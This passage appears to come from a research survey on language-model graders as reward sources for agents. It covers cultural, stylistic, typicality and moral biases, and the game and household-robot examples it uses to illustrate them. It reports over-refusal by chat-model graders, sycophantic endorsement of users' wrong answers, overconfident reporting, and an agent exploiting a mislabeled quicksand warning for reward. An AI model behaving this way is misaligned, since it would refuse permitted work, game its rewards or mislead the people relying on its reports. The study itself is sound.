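They then trained language models on a general reward and on a larger version of their cultural reward. The table shows the trained models' CultureForest scores.

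| Language model | Before training | General reward | Cultural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 24.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 29.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.9 | 31.9 | 51.8 |

This is direct evidence, though the agents only wrote advice. The large drops may overstate how much the models' manners worsened, because answers in an invalid format also lose points, and such answers caused most of a smaller drop elsewhere in the study. On the study's own test, the general reward improved two of the three models, but the cultural reward did better for all three, partly because it learned from the same kind of automatic grading that the test uses.

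Reward models may respond to superficial signs of a culture instead of its customs. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Changing the custom described should affect the score, but removing the culture's name, translating the answer or rephrasing it should not. The best reward models mostly behaved this way, but for weaker ones the superficial edits mattered more. Some also favored answers in English.

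Zhang and colleagues also trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The reward models that scored higher on their cultural test generally produced chatbots that did better on other cultural tests. Accuracy on their test accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the chatbots' scores. So for text at least, indirect tests of a reward model can predict how a language model trained with it will behave.

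### Does a language model have a culture?

Some results suggest that language models default to generic values rather than distinctly American or Western ones, even though much of their training text is American or Western. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), GPT-4 and people from several countries described the social norms in film stories. GPT-4's descriptions weren't necessarily wrong, but they were much more generic. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for different countries, the results clustered near the middle of most scales, far from the countries' real survey values.

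In the dictator game, one player decides alone how to split a sum of money with another. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that language models often strongly prefer fair splits, but that the system prompt significantly changes what they do. A grader with a similar preference could be costly for someone who wants an agent to negotiate a high salary.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the idea that these measurements reveal stable values. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

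They also revisited a study that had forced models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Its main conclusions did not hold up once indifference was an allowed answer.

This is a strong objection to using a survey to claim that a model "has" a certain culture, but a weaker objection to worrying about rewards. A designer usually picks one prompt and one answer format and collects thousands of labels with them, so the agent learns whatever preferences that wording produces. If the preferences change with the wording, the designer also can't rely on a published survey to predict them. Varying the wording between labels would average out some of the arbitrary shifts, and allowing the answer "neither" would avoid forced choices. The objection also applies less to driving rules, where a local authority has settled the right answer.

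The simplest remedy is to tell the grader which culture it is judging for, which *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) calls cultural prompting. Khan and colleagues found that even carefully optimized cultural prompts produced erratic answers unlike those of real people. Giving the grader more detail about the user can introduce stereotypes. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models the age, sex, race, education and income of 9,249 Americans and asked which kinds of music each person liked. The models overstated how many kinds people liked and caricatured differences by gender and race. A robot owner would do better to describe what they want ("keep the ketchup in the cupboard") than who they are.

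### Long, confident and full of jargon

A text's style also affects how reward models score it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three chat models with those of people.

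The models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60 percent of the time and disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 percent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement exceeded 50 percent. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

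Part of the cause appears to be a slight imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, labelers chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but disagreement about flattery and lists rose slightly.

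*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent reward models and an older one, and tried a correction that needs no retraining.

| Feature | What the reward models did | Does the correction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them | Yes |
| Doubt | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure" | Yes |
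| Position in a list | Results varied by 2 to 28 percent with the answer's position | Yes, for three models |
| Agreement with the user | The models endorsed a user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time, on questions they could otherwise answer | No |
| Resemblance to a particular language model's writing | Correlation with reward averaged about 0.1, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | Unlikely, because style is entangled with content |

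The newer models' penalty for length is probably an overcorrection. Developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of the models chose short wrong answers over long correct ones.

The correction works on the list of numbers, h, that represents a text inside the reward model just before it computes the score. To correct for length, the researchers average h over many long answers and over short answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents "longer". They then remove that direction from every new text:

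h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α to 1 removes all of h's component along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the reward is half the first number plus the second, the text's score falls from 5.5 to 4, and length no longer affects it.

Removing the length direction lowered accuracy on a general test slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to math problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The method fails for agreement because the same direction covers agreeing with a wrong user and agreeing with a right one, so reducing one reduces the other. Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. For two of the reward models, removing half of the directions for stated confidence made their preferences track correctness better, but removing all of them made their preferences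 track it much worse.

A reward model's general accuracy is a poor measure of these biases. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were each about 83 percent accurate on ordinary comparisons. After the researchers added misleading features such as attractive formatting, one model reversed 11 percent of its correct judgments and the other reversed 23 percent.

### When style can reach an agent

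Many agents never write anything, and for them style matters only if it differs between events. Suppose a reward model adds b for every word in a caption. An event with a longer caption then gains b times the difference in length over an event with a shorter one, but the bonus doesn't affect the ranking if all captions have the same length.

Suppose a robot has time for one job, and its reward model adds a bonus of 0.05 for each word in the job's description. "The robot waters the plants" has 5 words. "The robot picks up the red cushion from the floor and puts it back on the left side of the sofa" has 21, so its bonus is 0.8 higher (16 × 0.05). Even if watering the plants is worth 0.5 more to the owner, the robot will pick up the cushion instead. A newer reward model that penalizes length would push the robot toward jobs that take fewer words to describe. Llama 2's preference for longer messages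 in NetHack may be an example of a bias toward length.

If a vision-language model writes the captions, tidying a room might lower the reward by shortening the caption, since a tidy room has fewer objects to list. Designers can prevent this by using a fixed-length template for every event, or by removing the length direction from the reward model.

Style matters more when the agent writes part of what the grader reads, because the agent can then earn more by changing its words and nothing else. Suppose the robot must report whether the stove is off, and it can sound confident or admit doubt. Fein and colleagues argue that the best score should go to a confident right answer, followed by a doubtful right answer, a doubtful wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. Give these scores of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the robot is right with probability p, it should sound confident when

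p > 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 0.5. Below that, admitting doubt pays better.

However, all five reward models generally scored a confident wrong answer higher than one that expressed doubt. If the confident wrong answer scores 0.4 instead of 0, sounding confident earns a higher expected reward at every value of p, and the robot learns never to admit doubt about the stove. One way to avoid this is to keep the report out of the language model's prompt. The robot could instead give a probability that the stove is off, and a short program could compare it with the reading from a sensor on the stove.

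## When the user wants something unusual

A user who doesn't share a language model's values or tastes can say so in the prompt. But the model still has to interpret the prompt, and its interpretation depends partly on what people usually want. It can therefore assume the user wants something common even when the prompt better fits something unusual.

### Weighing the words against the odds

Suppose 95 percent of owners who ask a robot to tidy the living room want the books on the floor put back on the shelf. The other 5 percent are sorting a collection and want the piles left alone. One owner says, "Tidy up, and mind the books." Half of the owners who are sorting would add that remark, but only one in twenty of the rest would, so an owner who is sorting is ten times as likely to make it.

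Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

odds of the unusual goal = (0.05 / 0.95) × 10 ≈ 0.53

Odds of 0.53 to 1 are a probability of about 34 percent, so shelving the books is still the better guess. The ratio has to pass 19 before the unusual goal becomes more likely than not, and reach 361 before its probability is 95 percent.

A language model may not do this calculation, but if it has learned what people tend to ask for, it could behave roughly as if it did. The calculation contains no error either. If the figures are right, shelving the books suits 66 of every 100 owners who make the remark. The other 34 get the wrong result every time, like the households that keep their ketchup in a cupboard.

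How bad each mistake would be also matters, but a label that records only the more likely goal leaves this out. If a grader's labels match the probabilities, the Bradley-Terry formula gives shelving a reward about 0.64 higher than leaving the piles. But wrongly shelving the books might destroy ten hours of sorting, while wrongly leaving them would waste a few minutes of the owner's time. The robot should leave the piles whenever the first mistake is more than 1.9 times as bad as the second.

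Real models also depart from the ideal calculation, partly because they differ in what they treat as usual. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, prompted nine open models to estimate how likely travelers were to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, and switching models changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. Two graders could therefore differ on whether an owner's wish is unusual.

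A chat model may also give the most likely answer far too often. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. In the OLMo-2 models, this mismatch grew at every training stage after pretraining. If a grader behaves the same way and assigns a 66 percent probability to the owner wanting the books shelved, it could favor shelving in 100 percent of its labels, and the fitted reward difference would be far larger than 0.64.

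### A reward for being typical

A preference for the usual can also come from the ratings that train a chat model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward for a response y as

reward(y) = true value(y) + α · ln p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives the response and α is the weight of the bias. Preference training ideally multiplies the old probability by exp(β × reward). Since exp(β · α · ln p) equals p raised to the power αβ, the result is

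new probability ∝ p(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true value(y))

(Zhang and colleagues use β for the penalty on drifting from the base model, which is the inverse, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.)

Any α above 0 makes the exponent larger than 1, which concentrates probability on the model's most likely outputs. Suppose three answers are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With an exponent of 2, these become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. With an exponent of 4, the first answer rises to 94 percent and the third falls below 0.1 percent.

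To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

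These measurements have two limitations. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if typical answers are clearer, part of α reflects real helpfulness. The researchers measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total log-probability of the response. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so the measured value can't be used directly in the exponent.

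A model that writes typical text does not necessarily reward it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of them. The trained models' stories were 7 to 25 percent less surprising per token to a model from the other family. But when asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, though it could have grown by up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. When asked which story was "more creative", trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to its own words in scrambled order, and one chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time.

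### The same term in an agent's reward

An agent trained from scratch has no base model to sharpen. If its reward contains α · ln p(c), where c is the caption of what it did, the term acts as a charge for unusual behavior. When the usual caption is k times as likely as the unusual one, the agent should choose the unusual behavior only if its true value is higher by more than

α · ln k

With α at 0.57 and k at 100, the penalty is about 2.6. Nobody seems to have measured α for captions, so this number only illustrates the size of the effect. A fine-tuned chat model would still occasionally give the rarer answer, but the agent's best policy is never to choose a behavior whose extra value is smaller than the penalty.

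If the reward penalizes the unusual way of doing a job more at every step, the penalties add up, just as a bonus for every step spent in a room does. The logarithm of a probability is also negative, so this term could teach an agent to end episodes early unless the designer shifts the reward's zero point.

### Agents asked to lose a negotiation

Kwon and colleagues test most directly whether an agent learns what a user asks for. The objectives they tested include both usual and unusual wishes, although they didn't set out to compare the two.

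In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers a split of some money, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. The agent decided whether to accept offers on behalf of five imaginary users. One user rejected offers below 30 percent of the money, and another those below 60 percent. Two more rejected unfair offers below $10 and below $100, respectively. The last rejected anything except exactly half. That preference is unusual because it means turning down even 70 percent of the money, yet both the labels and the trained agent were right every time. The task was easy, however, since almost every random offer should be rejected, and a small supervised model also got a perfect score.

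In the matrix games, the objectives were all well-known ideas from economics:

| Objective | Outcome the user wants | Accuracy of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | The largest combined payoff | 100% |
| Equality | The same payoff for both players | 100% |
| Rawlsian fairness | The best payoff for whoever gets less | 75% |
| Pareto-optimality | Neither player could gain without the other losing | 75% |

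The two weaker results are probably due to the objectives being difficult rather than unusual. When asked to define each objective, GPT-3 got Rawlsian fairness partly wrong. Its definition of Pareto-optimality was right, but it didn't always apply it correctly.

The negotiation task is more informative because one of its styles goes against the purpose of negotiating. The agent and a partner divided up books, hats and balls, and each could earn at most 10 points. GPT-3 saw three labeled examples of the style with short explanations, but no definition. The trained agents behaved like this:

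| Style | What the user wants | Average lead over partner | Proposals and replies that were new | Talks ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never make the same proposal twice | 0.17 points | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Get fewer points than the partner | −2.95 points | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Get more points than the partner | 2.92 points | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keep making the same proposal | 1.36 points | 52% | 82% |

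Few people want their negotiator to lose, but the push-over agent lost by almost exactly as much as the competitive agent won. GPT-3 also labeled the stubborn style correctly 97 percent of the time, although repeating one proposal is unusual advice for negotiators.

These results give no sign that unusual objectives did worse. Llama 2's response to the "Monster Slayer" prompt in NetHack is consistent with this, because the request overrode a default that most users would have wanted to keep. But Kwon and colleagues' prompts stated the objective or illustrated it with labeled examples, which is strong evidence about what the user wants. A bias toward usual objectives should be strongest when the request is brief or ambiguous, and they tested few prompts of that kind. In one such test, which gave a single unexplained example in the Ultimatum Game, accuracy fell sharply.

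### Instructions that go against habit

For newer models, the evidence is indirect. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked for conventions in the data used to train models to follow instructions, then wrote 1,012 questions that require breaking those conventions, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives English scores for the best model overall, OpenAI's o3, and for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons before answering.

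| Kind of instruction | Example or description | o3 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no right option | 57 | 6 | 35 |
| Intentional flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence and two in the second | 88 | 57 | 36 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Unconventional format | Give ten pieces of advice without lists or paragraphs | 68 | 58 | 22 |
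| Deliberate errors | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Misleading resemblance | A problem that looks like a classic one but needs a different approach | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Changed instruction | An instruction that changes partway through | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answer | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| **Overall** | | **76** | **54** | **40** |

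Skill at following ordinary instructions was a poor predictor of these scores. The version of Qwen3 without reasoning ranked 5th of 15 models on IFEval, a standard instruction-following test, and 15th on this one. Reasoning helped overall but made Qwen3 worse at three of the eight kinds. It was especially bad at pointing out that a question had no right answer.

The overall score mixes several abilities. Getting exactly five answers wrong requires careful counting as well as a willingness to be wrong, while a model scores well on question correction by not taking the user's request at face value. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compare the instructions to IQ-test puzzles and don't claim that they are useful in themselves. The scores come from models that were current in 2025, and they measure writing, not grading. The scores show that training conventions can override a clear and harmless request,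 which is different from refusing one on moral grounds.

A grader for an unusual user often has to reason from a premise that is false for most people, such as "in this house, clean mugs belong on the desk". *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ability with logic problems. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, had to judge what followed from given premises and ignore whether the statements were true. They were right 72 percent of the time when the logical answer agreed with the facts, and 58 percent when it didn't. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen this gap, but negation did, to more than 30 points for two kinds of argument.

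The researchers cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 by first asking the model whether the conclusion was believable and then giving it the logic problem in a separate step. Putting both requests in one prompt did not help. A designer could copy this by asking the grader how the user's goal differs from the usual one before showing it any captions.

More recent work suggests that a model can represent what someone wants and still give its default response. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested six models on messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some people wanted criticism and others only wanted the work acknowledged. A simple classifier could tell the two apart perfectly from each model's internal representations. Yet three of the models respected the wish for acknowledgment only 57 to 65 percent of the time, and otherwise gave unrequested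 feedback. The other three respected it 82 to 93 percent of the time. In the weaker models, strengthening the internal signal for the person's wish raised the figure to between 85 and 98 percent. These are small models, and graders may behave differently, but the result means that a wrong label doesn't prove the grader misunderstood the request.

### Users who forgot to say something

The main argument for defaults is that most people leave things out because they expect others to fill them in. In the example with the books, a robot that shelves them whenever an owner says only "tidy up" is wrong less than 3 percent of the time, because half of the owners who are sorting their books and want the piles left alone would have mentioned them. A robot that did nothing without an explicit instruction would annoy nearly everyone.

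This is a good argument for using the prior when the user is silent, but a much weaker one for letting it outweigh what the user said. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether models can guess the goals that a person left out of a robot's instructions. One of its prompts separates the two cases by telling the model to keep every stated goal and add whatever it thinks is missing, so defaults can fill gaps but can't replace a request. This rule doesn't settle ambiguous remarks like "mind the books", because the model must first decide what the stated goal is.

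The errors also fall on the same people each time. A grader that is right for 95 percent of users may still be wrong about a user with unusual habits in the kitchen, the living room and the garden.

### Examples, exclusions and questions

Giving the model labeled examples is the best-supported remedy. If each example is three times as likely to come from someone with the unusual goal as from someone with the common one, three independent examples give a ratio of 27, enough to outweigh prior odds of 19 to 1 against the unusual goal. In Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task, a supervised model needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3's performance with three.

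The explanations attached to the examples affected labeling accuracy most. For the stubborn style, accuracy was 91 percent when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", and 93 percent when they changed the example negotiations. It fell to 79 percent when they changed or removed the explanations. The researchers also asked ten people to each choose a style and pick three examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated agents trained on their examples 3.72 on average, and agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed 1.56.

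Exclusions ("don't put the books on the shelf") are less reliable. Joishy and colleagues' results on negation are one reason for caution. Another is that a model told to avoid one default may fall back on the next. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52 percent. Similarly, a robot told not to shelve the books might stack them neatly on the table, which would also ruin the sorting. "Leave every pile exactly where it is" states the outcome the owner wants, so the robot has less to guess.

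Designers can also ask the grader for probabilities instead of a verdict. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o's answers against real opinion surveys. The error fell by more than half when they asked it for the whole distribution of answers instead of having it answer as one simulated person at a time. If a grader reported a 34 percent chance that the unusual goal was the intended one, the designer could weigh how bad each mistake would be, or notice that the request was ambiguous and ask the owner.

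One good question can settle the matter. Suppose the robot asks whether to leave the piles, and owners answer correctly 99 percent of the time. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 99 and raises the probability of the unusual goal from 34 to 98 percent. Knowing what to ask is harder. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29 percent of models' attempts to learn a user's preferences produced answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer would have.

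Their own method first learns from many users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It picks five questions for each new user, updates its estimates after every answer, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. Its answers matched simulated users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated users differed in the style of explanation they wanted, so the test didn't cover preferences about a robot's behavior. Because the method also relies on a prior, a user with an unusual combination of preferences could still get wrong guesses about anything it didn't ask.

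### How to detect the pull in a trained agent

A direct test would need two equally hard goals, one usual and one unusual. For example, the robot could put ten books on a shelf or stack them in a tower in the middle of the floor. Researchers would assign one of the two goals to each person in a large group and ask them to write instructions. For each phrase, they would divide how often it appears in instructions for the tower by how often it appears in instructions for the shelf. A higher ratio would mean that the phrase points more strongly to the tower. The researchers would then train agents on a grader's preferences, using instructions with ratios of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and record the ratio at which the agents start building towers.

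A late switch wouldn't prove much by itself, because if only 5 percent of owners want towers, an ideal grader also switches only when the ratio passes 19. The researchers should therefore state in the grader's prompt that half of all owners want a tower. The grader should then switch as soon as the ratio is above 1. If agents still shelved the books at a ratio of 10, that would show that the inherited prior was overriding information in the prompt.

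Training other agents on hand-written rewards for each goal would show whether building towers is harder to learn than shelving. Another comparison could replace the words for both outcomes in the captions with invented words that the prompt defines. If the pull toward shelving then disappeared, the familiar wording probably caused it. The clearest sign of a distortion would be a robot that keeps shelving the books after its owner has said, "Build a tower out of the books and leave it in the middle of the floor," when an agent trained on a hand-written reward builds the tower without difficulty.

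## A chat model's caution and moral judgments in game and task agents

Assistant training teaches a language model to be cautious about anything that sounds harmful, and the model can apply this caution where nobody is at risk. The clearest case is over-refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program, because it resembles a harmful one.

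Suppose a game studio has a chat model grade an agent that will play the enemy in a war game. The model might decline to compare two captions about shelling a town. It might compare them but mark down the attack, although no player can win without attacking. Or it might choose the caption in which the tanks stay put, because waiting harms nobody directly.

Even a slight aversion to attacking can change an agent's behavior, because the penalty adds up over repeated attacks. Suppose winning is worth 1, a plan with five attacks wins 60 percent of the time, and waiting wins 30 percent. If the designer adds the language model's reward to the game's own, and each attack scores c less than waiting, the agent should stop attacking once 5c exceeds 0.3, or c exceeds 0.06. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, c reaches 0.06 when the grader picks the peaceful caption in about 51.5 percent of comparisons.

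A chat model's caution doesn't always stop it from rating kills highly in a game. In NetHack, the chat version of Llama 2 ranked "You kill the newt!" among the best messages, though only after the researchers had replaced its default system prompt and hinted that killing monsters was good play.

### Comparisons that go missing

When a model refuses to answer, the designer gets no label. In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues searched each of Llama 2's answers for a label, asked again if they found none, and dropped the pair if the second answer had none either. The response rate was around 90 percent for most prompts, which would leave roughly 50,000 of their 500,000 pairs unlabeled. They don't report what those pairs were about, and many of the failures may have been formatting errors rather than refusals.

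The subject of the missing pairs matters more than their number. Suppose a grader that always answered would prefer "The tanks take the bridge" to "The tanks wait at the river" in 70 of 100 comparisons. Now remove 40 of its answers in two different ways:

| Missing answers | Prefers the attack | Prefers waiting | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 40 at random | 42 | 18 | 0.85 |
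| 40, all where it would have chosen the attack | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Labels missing at random don't change the reward, but if the model declines to answer only when it would have to endorse violence, taking the bridge loses its whole advantage. The designer would probably not notice, because the reward model fits the surviving labels well and also predicts held-out labels well, since they have the same gaps. If only one pair in ten involves violence, the overall response rate is still 96 percent.

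If a grader refuses every comparison involving an attack, the reward model has no labels for attacks and has to score them by their resemblance to other captions. The most similar caption might be "The tanks come under fire", and the reward model would then give an attack the score for being attacked.

In practice, refusals cluster on certain questions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two moral dilemmas to GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. o1-mini refused 0.1 percent of the trolley requests and 33.1 percent of the footbridge requests. GPT-4o rarely refused either, but it gave evasive answers to 26.1 percent of the trolley requests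 and 9.2 percent of the footbridge requests. A program that searches answers for a verdict would lose both the refusals and the evasive answers.

For o1-mini's footbridge answers, the treatment of refusals decides which side wins. It said "yes" to pushing in 40.1 percent of all requests and "no" in 19.4 percent. Leaving aside its few evasive answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

| Treatment of refusals | Share for pushing | Implied reward for pushing, relative to not pushing |
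|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 67% | +0.73 |
| Count each as half a vote for each side | 61% | +0.45 |
| Count them as "no" | 43% | −0.27 |

These numbers only illustrate the effect, because they come from requests for advice rather than comparisons of captions. Counting a refusal as "no" is also a guess about what the model would have answered. When ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet replied that an AI has no moral preferences, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* instead used a second request that told it to choose one of the options. This recovers the label, although the model may answer differently under pressure than it would freely. At a minimum, designers should check the response rate separately for each kind of event.

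### Preferring to do nothing

Omission bias, the greater tolerance for harm caused by inaction than by action, seems to be stronger in language models than in people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people.

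In a second study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias and another bias that people didn't share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. Such a model would tend to answer "no" both when asked whether a robot should wake its sleeping owner and when asked whether it should let the owner sleep.

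A household robot could inherit either bias. Suppose a room is filling with smoke and the robot can break a window. A grader with omission bias may score waiting above breaking it, because the robot itself would cause that damage. The bias toward answering "no" would affect rewards built from yes-or-no questions. Since Cheung and colleagues found it in moral dilemmas, it could lower the scores of morally charged events relative to neutral ones. Asking each question in two opposite wordings and averaging the answers should remove most of it.

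All of this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't fit every model. o1-mini showed no preference for inaction in its trolley answers, endorsing pulling the lever in 99.2 percent of them, while GPT-4o endorsed it in 41.5 percent. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' verdicts could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

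Moral wording can change a model's choices in an otherwise similar game. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), nine models played the prisoner's dilemma and a game about paying into a shared fund. Some versions were neutral, and in others the selfish choice meant breaking a contract, violating users' privacy or polluting. With the moral wording, all nine models cooperated more and earned less. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rose from 33 to 76 percent, and its payoff, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, fell from 68 to 24 percent. Qwen3-235B's cooperation rose only from 0 to 8 percent. The study tested models as players, but if models used as graders react the same way, they could reward an agent differently for the same move depending on whether it is described as "breaks the treaty" or "moves troops across the line".

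### Moral penalties in text adventures

The direct evidence comes from agents whose designers deliberately gave them a moral penalty. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues spent six months marking every morally significant event in the source code of 25 text adventures from the 1980s, which ran to more than 400,000 lines. They rated the severity of each harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of its harmful acts toward others in an episode.

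The games' own scores are a poor guide to morality. One game awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives the same punishment for torture as for ruffling leaves. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

To steer the agents, Hendrycks and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on people's judgments of everyday moral situations. It isn't a chat model. It read each action the agent was considering as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." If its immorality score passed a threshold, they changed the agent's estimate of the action's value:

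Q′ = Q − 10

A deduction of 10 worked almost as a ban. In another version, the researchers left the estimates unchanged and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent did something immoral. They also tried both versions with their own human labels in place of the language model's.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
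| Language model, reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Language model, near-ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Human labels, reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Human labels, near-ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the language model's near-ban, immorality fell by 39 percent with almost no loss in performance. (The text of the paper gives 64 percent, which doesn't match its table.) The reward penalty, the version closest to a language-model reward, reduced immorality somewhat less. One reason is that the agent still gains from a theft that leads to a reward of 1 if the penalty is only 0.5. Another is that the agent has to commit the harm before it can learn about the penalty, whereas the near-ban reduced harm from the start of training. However, a reward penalty can take into account what happened after an action, such as someone drowning because the agent did something as harmless-sounding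 as opening a valve.

The small loss in performance under the ban is weak evidence about more capable agents, because none of the agents tested got even 4 percent of the way through the games. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts and still reach an immorality score of 14.12, so finishing the games evidently takes a fair amount of harm. A more capable agent under the same ban would run into acts that it needs but can't perform.

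Sagar's *Patronus* comes closer to testing a chat model's judgments. Qwen3-14B labeled descriptions of events that the human annotators had already marked in five of the games, using five virtues, such as care, and five opposing vices, such as harm. With equal weights, each virtue raised an action's value by 2 and each vice lowered it by 2. This reduced vices per percentage point of progress from 0.09, the rate for agents without moral guidance, to 0.03, while completion fell from 6.55 to 6.29 percent. In the same tests, the RoBERTa near-ban reduced completion to 5 percent and didn't reduce vices.

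But Sagar counted vices and virtues with the same labels that had steered the agents, so some of the improvement was built into the measurement. Sagar also checked 150 of the labels, agreed completely with 70.7 percent and found 19.3 percent entirely wrong.

One of Qwen3's labeling mistakes seems to reflect its habits as an assistant. When a player in the game *Enchanter* tries to enter a dangerous area, the game blocks the move and prints a warning about quicksand. Qwen3 labeled this event as care, presumably because a warning is a caring thing to write. The agent therefore received credit for care when it tried to walk into quicksand. One agent exploited this error heavily by triggering the warning repeatedly. Its total for care was 2.65 with *Enchanter* included and 0.0025 without it.

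### Adding the penalty after training

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, contains 134 text games in which the player chooses among listed actions, with labels for killing, deception, stealing and other violations. Its creators used the same kind of penalty as Hendrycks and colleagues, based on another small language model. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran that method on ten of the games and compared it with steering agents only after they had finished training. Their steered agents choose actions with probability

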